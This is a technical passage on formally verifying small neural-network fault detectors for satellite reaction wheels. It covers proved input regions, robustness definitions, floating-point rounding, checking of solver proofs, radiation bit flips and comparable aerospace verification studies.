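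Computing time is a smaller problem. Katz and colleagues needed less than 0.003 seconds per image on a laptop. For the wheel, it would be best to vary the raw series, so that the check includes the changepoint search. At a tenth of a second per series on a laptop, 1,000 variations would take about 100 seconds. On a processor 50 times slower, they would take almost an hour and a half per wheel. Running 1,000 variations for each of four wheels would therefore not fit into one four-hour window, but running a few hundred for each would.

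Neither random variations nor the score gap can detect a stable error. If the changepoint search misses the same jump in every variation, the resulting histograms will all be wrong in similar ways. The network may then give the same wrong answer every time, and the check will accept it.

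## Regions of input with a guaranteed class

A local robustness proof covers only inputs close to one time series. Longuet and colleagues also used Marabou to look for, for each class, a short list of constraints such that the network assigns that class to every histogram that meets them. They found such lists for three of the C network's four classes and for none of the D network's classes.

The researchers derived the constraints from features of the histograms in their data, so that a large majority of those histograms would satisfy them. The features were the highest value in each bin, a weighted sum of all the bins, and averages over neighbouring bins.

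### The constraints

For each class, the researchers recorded the highest value that any correctly classified histogram reaches in each bin. These values are the upper limits of the class envelope, and the lower limit is always 0. A class envelope surrounds all the histograms of a class, whereas the envelopes in the robustness experiments surround perturbed copies of one series.

The class envelopes overlap too much to guarantee a class by themselves. With lower limits of 0, all four envelopes contain the empty histogram, which has 0 in every bin. The network gives that histogram one class, so at least three of the envelopes contain a counterexample.

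The weighted sum multiplies the value in each bin by the bin's number:

W = Σ i·h_i = 1·h_1 + 2·h_2 + … + M·h_M

Higher bins hold larger rises in friction, so W increases as the rises get larger. If the values in the bins add up to 1, W is the average bin number. W does not separate the classes by itself either, but together with the envelopes it separates C1 from C3.

A histogram can respect every upper limit and have an ordinary weighted sum but still look unlike anything in the data, for example because three neighbouring bins are all near their limits at once. A mean over a sliding window of k bins detects this:

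m_i = (h_i + h_{i+1} + … + h_{i+k−1}) / k, for i = 1, …, M − k + 1

The formula in the paper by Longuet and colleagues sums over M bins and divides by M. M is almost certainly a misprint for k, because a sum over M bins would run past the end of the histogram at every position except the first. For "no C", Longuet and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest mean at each position. Windows of three and four bins separated the class best.

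All these constraints are linear, so Marabou can check them in the same way as the robustness queries.

### The proved regions

Marabou proved that each of the following sets of constraints guarantees a class.

| Class | Weighted sum | Other constraints | Histograms outside the sum interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No C | 0.51 to 1 | "No C" envelope, limits on means over 3 and 4 bins | 4 (1.3%) |
| C1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | C1 envelope | 30 (11%) |
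| C3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | C3 envelope | 0 |

Suppose a run has ten matched rises in friction, with six in bin 1, three in bin 2 and one in bin 3, and the bins add up to 1. The histogram is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, …), and its weighted sum is

1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5

This sum is in the C1 interval. If the C1 envelope allows up to 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first four bins (limits invented for this example), the histogram also fits the envelope, and the network must output C1. Moving one rise up by one bin adds 0.1 to the sum. Noise could therefore move three rises up by one bin each without changing the class, as long as no bin exceeds its limit. A fourth such move would bring the sum to 1.9, where the proof no longer applies, although the network might still output C1.

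The published intervals leave the numbering of the bins unclear. If the numbering starts at 1 and the bins add up to 1, the weighted sum cannot be below 1, yet the "no C" interval runs from 0.51 to 1. The numbering may start at 0, as is usual in Python, or the C histogram may add up to less than 1 because the software divides by all the jumps in the run. If the numbering starts at 0, the weighted sum in the example would be 0.5, which is in none of the three intervals. Anyone reusing the intervals would have to resolve this first.

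A run with no matched rise and fall presumably produces an empty C histogram, whose weighted sum is 0 under either numbering. This is the clearest case of "no C", but it lies outside the proved region. Engineers could check it by running the network once on the empty histogram.

### How much the regions cover

The C1 and C3 regions together contain about 500 of the 792 series with anomaly C, or 63%. Most of the rest are C2 series, for which there is no region. The "no C" figure comes from the sample of 300 series used in the robustness experiments, of which only 50 are nominal. If all four excluded histograms were nominal, the interval would exclude 8% of the nominal series in the sample.

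New series will probably fit the constraints less well, because the researchers set the limits using the same histograms they then counted. By the same reasoning as for perturbed copies, a new value has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the highest of n earlier values. With 264 C3 series and about 36 bins, up to 14% of new C3 histograms could exceed the envelope in at least one bin, even though the constraints exclude none of the existing C3 histograms.

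### Why C2 and D are harder

C2 lies between C1 and C3, so its region has to avoid a boundary on both sides. The region's shape may also be a problem, because linear constraints always produce a region that contains the average of any two histograms in it. If the network classifies two histograms as C2 but their average as C3, no list of linear constraints can include both histograms and guarantee C2. Engineers could test the average of every pair, since 264 C2 series form only about 35,000 pairs.

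Verification might succeed on several smaller regions where it fails on one large region. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) generated such regions automatically. It grouped labelled inputs into clusters by distance and split any cluster with more than one label until each had a single label. A solver then checked each cluster against every wrong label separately. In tests on handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance, some regions were safe against all wrong labels and others only against particular ones.

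*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes another automatic method, which repeatedly halves the input space and collects the boxes that appear safe. Its guarantee is weaker than Marabou's because a small share of each box may still be unsafe.

For C2, engineers could also aim for a weaker guarantee, which Gopinath and colleagues call targeted robustness. They could try to prove that the network classifies no histogram in a region as "no C", rather than that it classifies every one as C2. The operator would then be certain to get an alarm, though perhaps with the wrong urgency. The same approach seems promising for anomaly D, because the D network missed no D series in the accuracy test. That network often confuses D2 with D3, so engineers may be unable to guarantee either level.

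For each of the 1,024 possible combinations of ReLU states, thirteen inequalities (ten for the ReLUs and three for the scores) describe exactly where the network outputs C2. But each inequality combines all the bins using trained weights, so no engineer could tell whether it makes physical sense. The constraints that Longuet and colleagues chose cover less of this region, but someone who knows bearings can judge whether they do.

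### What engineers can do with a region

The data influenced only where the researchers set the regions' limits. The region proofs do not depend on ten perturbed copies or on any list of disturbances.

Engineers can also treat the constraints as a specification. They can ask whether a bearing with a serious fault could produce a histogram in the "no C" region, and change the limits if it could. They cannot answer this with Marabou alone, because it depends on how bearings behave. If the team retrains the network, it can keep the specification and rerun the proofs.

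Running the network on a single observed histogram already gives its class, so knowing that the histogram lies in a region adds only that many similar histograms would get the same class. This could save some work in robustness studies. In a perturbation envelope where each bin i ranges from u_i to v_i, the weighted sum ranges from Σ i·u_i to Σ i·v_i. If both sums and all the bin limits satisfy the C1 constraints, the whole envelope is C1 and Marabou does not need to run again.

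The proofs also don't protect against errors in the pipeline. If the changepoint search misses the larger rises in a C1 wheel, the histogram may fall in the "no C" region, where the network is certain to give the wrong answer.

Longuet and colleagues suggest their method could help define verified safe regions within the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a reaction wheel, those conditions would include spin rate, temperature and sensor noise. Nobody has shown which values of these keep the histogram inside a verified region, so engineers cannot yet translate the regions into operating limits.

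The on-board software could still check each histogram as it arrives. For C1 or C3, this would take fewer than 40 comparisons if the histogram has 36 bins. Engineers could also use the share of histograms outside the regions to judge how well the simulator matches the real wheel. If 20% of a healthy wheel's histograms fell outside the "no C" sum interval, compared with 1.3% in the simulated sample, they would have good reason to distrust the detector's accuracy figures for that wheel.

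### Definitions of global robustness

Longuet and colleagues present the regions under the heading "Global Robustness", a term that elsewhere usually refers to a property of pairs of inputs. Its simplest form requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to have the same class. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be closer than ε.

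Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, solve this problem by ignoring inputs about which the network is unsure. They convert the scores y_j into probabilities with the softmax function and use the highest probability as the confidence:

confidence = e^(y_max) / Σ e^(y_j)

Two neighbouring inputs must then have the same class if the network's confidence for at least one is above a threshold τ. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this version asymmetric and propose a symmetric one, which applies only if the confidence for both inputs is above τ. The symmetric version allows a confident C1 to become an unconfident "no C", which is acceptable if a person checks all unconfident answers.

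Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use the gap between the two highest scores instead of a probability. They look for the smallest gap δ at which a given perturbation can no longer change the class. They object that some earlier definitions, which limit how much the scores may change, do not show whether the class stays the same.

The toy network solved by hand earlier shows how the definitions differ. The gap between its class 1 and class 2 scores is h1 − h2 − 0.1, so moving each input by up to 0.05 changes the gap by at most 0.1.

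| Definition | When neighbouring inputs must agree | Threshold at which the toy network passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Always | None |
| Asymmetric confidence | At least one is above τ | τ = 52.5% |
| Symmetric confidence | Both are above τ | τ = 51.2% |
| Score gap | One has a gap of at least δ | δ = 0.1 |

The symmetric threshold corresponds to a gap of only 0.05. Two inputs with different classes and gaps above 0.05 have scores that differ by more than 0.1, which is more than the perturbation can change the score.

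The reaction wheel result satisfies none of these definitions. It specifies neither a distance nor a confidence, and it gives no guarantee for most of the input space. It establishes a property of a region instead:

for every h that meets the C1 constraints, Class(h) = C1

Within the region, this guarantee is stronger than the definitions based on pairs, because any two histograms have the same class however far apart they are. It also specifies the class, so a network that swapped C1 and C3 everywhere would fail the region proofs, although it could pass every test in the table. However, a histogram just inside the region may have a neighbour just outside with a different class.

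A proof about pairs of inputs should also be feasible for the wheel's networks. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used Marabou to search two copies of a network for two neighbouring inputs that violate the property. For a network that rates credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%. Two copies of a wheel network have 20 ReLUs, which allow at most about a million combinations of active and inactive states. TwoSafe, the tool from the 2026 paper, has verified a much larger network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs.

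The score gap would suit the wheel better than a confidence threshold. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so the 2024 method has to approximate it, with an error bound of about 28 percentage points for four classes. To guarantee robustness above 90% confidence, engineers would have to prove robustness above 62% confidence for the approximated network. The score gap is the difference between two outputs, so Marabou can handle it exactly.

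Engineers would also have to decide which histograms to include. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a property that covers all inputs also covers meaningless ones, and that a formal description of the meaningful ones rarely exists. For the wheel, part of that description is known, since no bin can be negative and the D histogram must add up to 1.

If the threshold is too high, the guarantee may apply to no input at all. Athavale and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk. They checked four test problems and found inputs above the threshold in all but aircraft collision avoidance. For the wheel, engineers could count the labelled histograms with a score gap of at least δ. If very few C1 histograms met this threshold, the proof would guarantee little about the wheels it is meant to protect.

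## From the verified model to the software on board

Marabou's proofs describe the trained networks as functions of real numbers. The program on a satellite differs from these functions because its processor rounds every result and radiation can alter the stored weights. A bug in Marabou could also have made a proof wrong. Longuet and colleagues report no verification of flight code. Because the networks have only ten hidden neurons, engineers could resolve most of these problems for the networks themselves, but doing the same for the data pipeline would be much harder.

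### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. The score for C1 is 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 1.016, and the score for C2 is 1.01, so in exact arithmetic the network outputs C1. If the processor adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 at every step, so C1 ends with 1.00 and the network outputs C2. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.016, then 1.016, which it rounds to 1.02, and the network outputs C1.

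Real processors keep more digits, but the effect is the same. The common 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It cannot represent 2^24 + 1, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 comes out as 1. In the 64-bit format, both give 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the network over real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the program that runs. They manipulated an image classifier so that its answers depended on the precision or the order of the additions. The same network could then classify 98.11% of the test images correctly in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. In one case, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to cause the switch. They tried four kinds of manipulation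 on eight verifiers, not including Marabou, and every verifier missed at least two.

Jia and Rinard had already used numerical errors to attack verifiers in 2021. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed program use different precisions.

Deliberate manipulation is unlikely for the reaction wheel, since the people who trained the networks want them to work. Ordinary rounding could still change the classification of an input near a decision boundary, but the network is small enough that engineers can calculate how near the input would have to be.

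### Proving a margin instead of a win

When a processor adds a constant to n products, the rounding error is at most about

(n + 1) · u · S

where S is the sum of the sizes of all the terms, ignoring their signs, and u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, in the 32-bit format. The limit holds for any order of addition.

Suppose a histogram's 36 bins add up to 1 and no weight or constant in the network is larger than 1 in size. For a hidden neuron, S is then at most 2, so the error is at most 37 × 0.00000006 × 2, or about 0.0000044. A class score combines ten hidden values of at most 2 each. The errors in those values contribute at most 0.000044 to the score's error, and new rounding contributes about 0.000014 more. Each score is therefore within about 0.00006 of its exact value, and the gap between two scores is within about 0.00012 of its exact value.

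Marabou could allow for this error with a small change to its queries. It would search for a histogram where C2 scores no more than 0.001 below C1, rather than one where C2 scores at least as high as C1. If none exists, rounding cannot change the answer from C1 to C2 anywhere in the box. Very large weights that nearly cancel each other would make S large, so the calculation would also show when a network is unusually sensitive to rounding.

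Engineers can get tighter limits if they know exactly how the program calculates. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at each step, gives limits that contain the program's result if it uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations as the program. A simple program on a single processor core can meet this condition. Engineers would have to check the compiled program, because a compiler can reorder additions or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once.

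### Verifying the network as C code

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether general software verifiers can do this. They translated neural networks into C, which fixes the number format and the order of operations. Each test program accepts any input in a stated range, runs the network, and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier must determine whether the program can reach that call.

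Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 such programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 and fails in 462. The researchers established most of the correct answers independently, for example by building networks with known behaviour or trying every possible 32-bit input. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program.

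On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. The table shows the four verifiers that solved the most programs.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Type of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 | False alarms |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 | None |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 | False alarms |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 | Violations declared safe |

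PeSCo's errors are the most serious because they would lead an engineer to accept an unsafe program. CBMC solved more than twice as many programs as ESBMC, but about a quarter of CBMC's verdicts were wrong.

Verifiers solved 42% of the single-layer programs on average, but less than 10% of the whole-network programs in every category. ESBMC's results are a rough guide for the wheel's networks, which have about 400 parameters (weights and constants) each. It solved all 12 programs with the smallest networks that encode logic puzzles, which have 122 to 322 parameters, but these networks have whole-number weights, which cause little rounding. Among networks trained to be insensitive to small input changes, ESBMC proved safety only for the narrowest, with fewer than 80 parameters. The wheel's networks are therefore probably too large for this approach without additional techniques, and a margin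 proof from Marabou looks more practical.

Performance has not improved steadily either. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

The wheel's networks use ReLUs, which need no mathematical library and add no rounding error. Other activation functions can lose basic properties in floating point. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases over the real numbers, but in the 32-bit format it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and slightly less for 15.000003.

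Most results about the mathematical network probably carry over to the program. Manino and colleagues translated into C 208 problems for which verifiers had found counterexamples over the real numbers, and all but two of the programs reproduced the violation. This does not show how often proofs of safety carry over, because they had no independent way to check those proofs.

### Whole-number arithmetic

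To save memory and power, engineers often quantise a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format can store them in steps of about 0.008, so each weight can be off by up to 0.004. In the example above, these errors could change a score by about 0.16, more than 2,000 times the limit for 32-bit rounding. A proof about the original weights would then be of little use for the quantised network.

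Engineers can avoid this problem by quantising first and giving Marabou the rounded weights. The proof would then cover the weights used on board, and the margin would only have to allow for rounding during the calculation. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising alternative to floating point because its rounding error has a known limit. A fixed-point program stores each number as a whole-number multiple of a fixed step, so addition is exact in any order as long as no result is too large for the format.

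### Rewriting the data pipeline

Engineers would normally rewrite the Python pipeline in a compiled language such as C for a satellite. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues consider their version of the detector fast enough to run on board, but a fast rewrite could still produce different histograms than the Python original.

Like noise, a rounding difference can move a jump into a different bin. If the rewritten pipeline changes each estimated jump in friction by up to 0.00001 and the bins are 0.05 wide, the chance that a particular jump is close enough to an edge to change bins is at most about 0.04%. With 26 jumps in a run, up to about one run in 100 would produce a different histogram. The network would often still give the same class, but the margin calculated above doesn't guarantee this because it covers only rounding inside the network.

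Using the 64-bit format in the pipeline would make rounding errors about 500 million times smaller and such changes extremely rare. Engineers should also run both versions on all 5,221 labelled series and compare the histograms as well as the final verdicts, because an error that leaves these verdicts unchanged could still change the verdicts on new series.

### Checking the solver's answers

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. Versions of ESBMC from 2022 and 2023 had a faulty algorithm, which the developers discovered only after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of their benchmark. Wrong verdicts on the current benchmark then fell from 295 to zero. Rounding inside a verifier can also cause errors. Szász and colleagues report that three of seven verifiers failed on a network that another team had designed to exploit such errors.

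If Marabou finds a counterexample, engineers can confirm it by running the network on that input. Confirming that no counterexample exists is harder. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac et al., 2024) describes verifying a mature solver directly as close to infeasible. Instead, the solver can produce a proof that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can verify.

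These proofs rely on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. It states that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives an obvious contradiction. The toy network from earlier shows how this works. In the ±0.05 box, h1 is at least 0.55 and h2 is at most 0.35. A counterexample needs a difference d = h1 − h2 of at most 0.1. Marabou would write the difference as an equation:

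h1 − h2 − d = 0

Multiplying by −1 gives −h1 + h2 + d = 0. The left side is at most −0.55 + 0.35 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it cannot be 0. The multiplier −1 is the entire certificate. Checking the multipliers requires only multiplication and addition, even though finding them can take a lot of work.

If Marabou splits the problem into cases, the proof is a tree with a certificate at the end of each branch. The checker must also confirm that the branches cover both states of every ReLU that Marabou split on. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of the proof depends heavily on the number of splits. With ten hidden neurons, the tree has at most 1,024 certificates. If each has about 20 multipliers, the total is at most about 20,000 numbers, which would fit in a small file.

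*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes Marabou's original proof-production method and a simple checker. Some of the certificates in the paper's tests were incorrect, although Marabou's conclusion that no counterexample existed was right. The method does not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof recording starts.

The checker itself can also be unreliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, in Imandra, a programming language with tools for proving that programs are correct. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its central step, the use of the Farkas lemma, is sound. They also proved some properties of the code that handles case splits and tighter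 bounds, but have not yet proved the whole checker correct. Imarabou is more reliable than the C++ checker but scales less well.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this work as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification and calls for similar checkers for other solvers. Longuet and colleagues report no certificates for the wheel's networks. Producing them should be practical, and engineers could also write a short independent program that solves all 1,024 ReLU cases using exact fractions. If both confirmed Marabou's result, a solver bug would be very unlikely to explain it.

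None of these checks can detect a mistake in how the verification problem was specified. If someone exports the weights in the wrong order or enters the wrong limits for a bin, even a correct certificate will apply to a different network or box. Engineers can catch many such mistakes by running the exported network and the original on the same histograms.

### Bit flips in orbit

Even correct software can fail when radiation hits a chip. A charged particle can flip a stored bit, and the effect depends on which bit it is. If a 32-bit weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent raises it to about 1.7 × 10^38, and the network's output becomes meaningless.

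The two networks together have about 830 weights and constants, which occupy about 26,500 bits. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites upset rates for different conditions, which we can use to estimate how often radiation would flip one of those bits in unprotected memory.

| Conditions | Upsets per bit per day | Average time between flips in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 5 × 10^−10 | About 200 years |
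| Geostationary orbit, quiet sun | 4.66 × 10^−9 | About 22 years |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10^−2 | About 5 minutes |

In low Earth orbit, an operator with a hundred satellites would see a bit flip in the weights about once every two years. That rate is an average, and flips could be more frequent during an extreme solar event. A flip stays in memory and could affect every verdict until the software reloads or corrects the weight.

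Safe-NEureka is a design for a chip component that runs neural networks on satellites. Its 16 processing units are split into two halves. In redundancy mode, both halves perform the same calculation one clock cycle apart, so that a single disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. The chip compares the two results before writing to memory and repeats that part of the calculation if they differ. In performance mode, the halves work on different data. In both modes, the controller runs as three copies, and a majority vote determines its output. Memory stores seven check bits with every 32 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

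Tedeschi and colleagues tested the design by simulating 100,000 faults in each scenario, one fault per run. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result. Redundancy mode reduced failures to 0.20% to 0.25%, and the chip corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits. The researchers used convolution layers, which are common in image processing, and did not expose a physical chip to radiation.

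The protected design needs 15% more chip area. On a typical layer, redundancy mode reduces speed by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, while performance mode reduces them by 5% and 11%. An operator could therefore use redundancy for critical tasks such as collision avoidance and switch it off when filtering images.

The reaction wheel detector does not need such a chip. Its two networks require about 800 multiplications per run, and a run lasts hours. With almost no extra memory or computing time, the on-board software could store three copies of the weights, calculate each verdict three times and take the majority. It could also compare the weights with a stored checksum before each run and reload them if they differ. This would restore the weights that Marabou verified but would not catch a fault during the calculation, so repeating the calculation is also worthwhile.

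Engineers could also verify the networks under bit flips. Each network has about 13,000 bits, so there are about 13,000 versions of it with one flipped bit. Checking one envelope for all of them would take about 40,000 Marabou queries, or just over an hour if each query took a tenth of a second. Flips that produce infinity or an invalid number would need separate handling. The checks would show which bits can change the class when corrupted, so engineers could protect those first.

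Range checks offer another defence. Tedeschi and colleagues describe Ranger, a method that cuts off values outside the range observed during earlier runs. For the wheel's networks, engineers could calculate a guaranteed range for each hidden value from the weights and the limits on the histogram. A value outside that range by more than a small rounding allowance would prove that a fault had occurred, but the check would miss a fault that produced a wrong value inside the range.

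The raw measurements take up more memory than the weights, so radiation has more bits to flip. A run of 80,000 spin rates and 80,000 friction values occupies about 5 million bits in 32-bit format. If a satellite with four wheels kept one run per wheel in unprotected memory, radiation would flip a bit in the data about every 100 days, even in low Earth orbit. Many of these flips would be harmless, but a flip in an exponent could turn a normal friction value into an enormous one and create a false changepoint. The software could reject physically impossible measurements before the changepoint search, but a smaller error might still pass this check and change the histogram.

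## Comparable aerospace networks and what standards ask for

Engineers were verifying neural networks for aircraft several years before Longuet and colleagues verified the reaction wheel detector. One of those earlier networks also monitors bearings. The earlier work has influenced what aviation authorities expect from machine learning, but none of the resulting documents applies to satellites.

### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

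The closest precedent is a network that estimates how long a bearing in aircraft equipment will last. The equipment maker Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied it in a project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance") and published their report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate supports maintenance on the ground, much as the wheel detector's alarm would. They combined formal methods with statistics to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

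Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, explain how such checks work. They trained and tested a deep convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input, on data from wearing bearings. They expressed two requirements, stability and monotonicity, as linear constraints. Stability means that a small change in the input changes the estimated life only slightly. Monotonicity concerns the trend of a condition indicator, a number that tracks wear, over a window of time. For example, engineers would expect that a steeper rise in wear never lengthens the estimated life.

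Monotonicity is closer to correctness than stability is, because it specifies the direction in which the answer should change. Longuet and colleagues report no such check for the wheel, but Marabou could do one. Let h be a C histogram, and let h′ be the same histogram after an amount t has moved up from bin i to bin i + 1:

h′_i = h_i − t and h′_{i+1} = h_{i+1} + t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ h_i

The solver would search for a case where the network reports an anomaly for h but "no C" for h′. In such a case, a larger rise in friction would silence the alarm. The query needs two copies of the network, so it has 20 ReLUs.

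Both requirements should hold for every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points in their test data. They left it to future work to show how well these local checks represent the global property. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for inputs that violate it, and a check is inconclusive when neither succeeds.

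EASA names scalability as the main challenge, but solvers have since improved. The bearing network is one of the test problems in the verification competition described earlier, where the best tool solved all 62 queries in 2026. EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. MLEAP moved on to speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*.

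### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

A fault detector can also use a network to predict the next measurement, then raise an alarm if the actual measurement differs too much. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths, 2021) derives a guaranteed limit on how often such a detector raises a false alarm. It cites a neural fault detector for reaction wheels from 2005, so using networks for fault detection is not new.

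Their network receives the current measurement and N earlier ones. Each contains sensor noise, so the method draws an ellipse around it that contains the noise-free value with probability p. It then calculates a larger ellipse that is certain to contain every prediction the network could make from values inside the input ellipses. To do so, it replaces each ReLU a = max(0, z) with quadratic conditions that the ReLU always satisfies, such as a(a − z) = 0. Finally, it widens the prediction ellipse to allow for noise in the new measurement. In one dimension, if the prediction must lie between 1.0 and 1.2 and the noise is at most 0.1, the detector raises an alarm for any measurement below 0.9 or above 1.3.

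If the network predicts accurately, a false alarm requires at least one of N + 2 noise values to leave its ellipse. For independent noise,

P(false alarm) ≤ 1 − p^(N+2)

Hashemi and colleagues set p to 95% and tried the detector on two simulated systems.

| Simulated system | Hidden neurons | Limit on false alarms | Observed false alarms | Alarm rate with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider on a rotating beam | 10 and 2 | 14.26% | 0.7% | 27.17% (vibration), 25.35% (shifted sensor) |
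| Two connected water tanks | 20 and 5 | 22.62% | 0% | 58.1% (partly blocked drain) |

The limit is far above the observed rate because a noise value outside its ellipse usually doesn't push the measurement out of the widened region. For a reaction wheel run of 80,000 measurements, a limit of 14.26% would allow about 11,400 false alarms. Raising p to 99.67% would lower the limit to 1% for the slider, but it would also make each noise ellipse 38% wider, which would hide more small faults. The method gives no limit on missed faults.

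It does cover the whole path from measurement to alarm, because the network takes the measurements directly. But engineers have to know the noise distribution and assume that the network's prediction error is negligible. The conformal detectors described earlier require neither, though they need calibration data that resemble the data in use.

### Boeing's networks

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, verified two networks that Boeing had developed. They used Venus, a solver that is sound and complete for ReLU networks, like Marabou. Venus turns each undecided ReLU into a choice between 0 and 1. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints are

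a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d and a ≤ z − l(1 − d), with d = 0 or 1

The constraints force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. A general optimisation program then searches for a counterexample.

One network classifies colour images of 255 × 255 pixels as showing a vehicle, a person or an unfamiliar object. It has roughly 100,000 neurons, and Venus could not process it efficiently until the researchers improved its encoding of convolutional networks. They tested 20 correctly classified images, allowing every pixel value to change by up to ε, with a limit of two hours per query.

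| ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the proofs cover changes of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image and too small for such an image to store. The classifier was also often wrong. Boeing set its thresholds to balance a false alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%, and a robustness proof does not improve either figure.

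The other network helps a small aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of one other vehicle, with two numbers for each position. It has two layers of 128 neurons and estimates the probability of a collision. If the estimate is above 75%, the aircraft abandons the landing. The last step uses a sigmoid function, which Venus doesn't support, so the researchers applied the threshold to the value before the sigmoid, where 75% corresponds to ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

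Venus resolved every query about this network in less than a second. In 50 safe situations, no input change of up to 1.5 produced a false warning. In 50 situations that led to a collision, small changes could remove the warning in two cases, and changes of up to 1.5 could remove it in five. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some of these are not errors, because a large enough change can turn a collision course into a safe one. The reaction wheel has the same problem near the border between two urgency levels. When the researchers varied one input at a time by up to 1, changing the other vehicle's speed caused three failures, while changing each of the other inputs caused one. The same test on the wheel's histograms would show which bins affect the output most.

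A later study checked intended behaviour rather than stability. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that he and two colleagues at Collins and Boeing used Marabou on a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But contrary to what was intended, it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A robustness test could miss such an error if the network makes it consistently.

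### Which limits recur

The wheel study has three main limits: its networks are small, most of its proofs concern stability, and the proofs don't cover the data pipeline. The other studies share some of these limits but not all.

| Network | Size | Guarantee | Where the guarantee starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction wheel | 10 hidden neurons each | Same class | Histograms |
| Bearing life | Up to 262,000 weights and constants in the competition | Stability, monotonicity | Condition indicators |
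| Slider and tank estimators | 12 and 25 hidden neurons | Limit on false alarms | Sensor measurements |
| Landing assistant | 256 hidden neurons | Same warning | Positions, headings, speeds |
| Image classifier | About 100,000 neurons | Same class | Pixels |

Network size is less of an obstacle to verification than it was in 2021, as the competition results show, although images remain difficult when every pixel can vary. Unverified preprocessing is common. Engineers usually compute condition indicators from raw signals such as vibration, and an aircraft has to estimate the position and speed of other traffic before a network can use them. The landing assistant's inputs have a direct physical meaning, so engineers can compare a tolerance in metres with the known error of a position sensor. They would have to work out how a sensor error changes a histogram bin before they could make the same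 comparison there.

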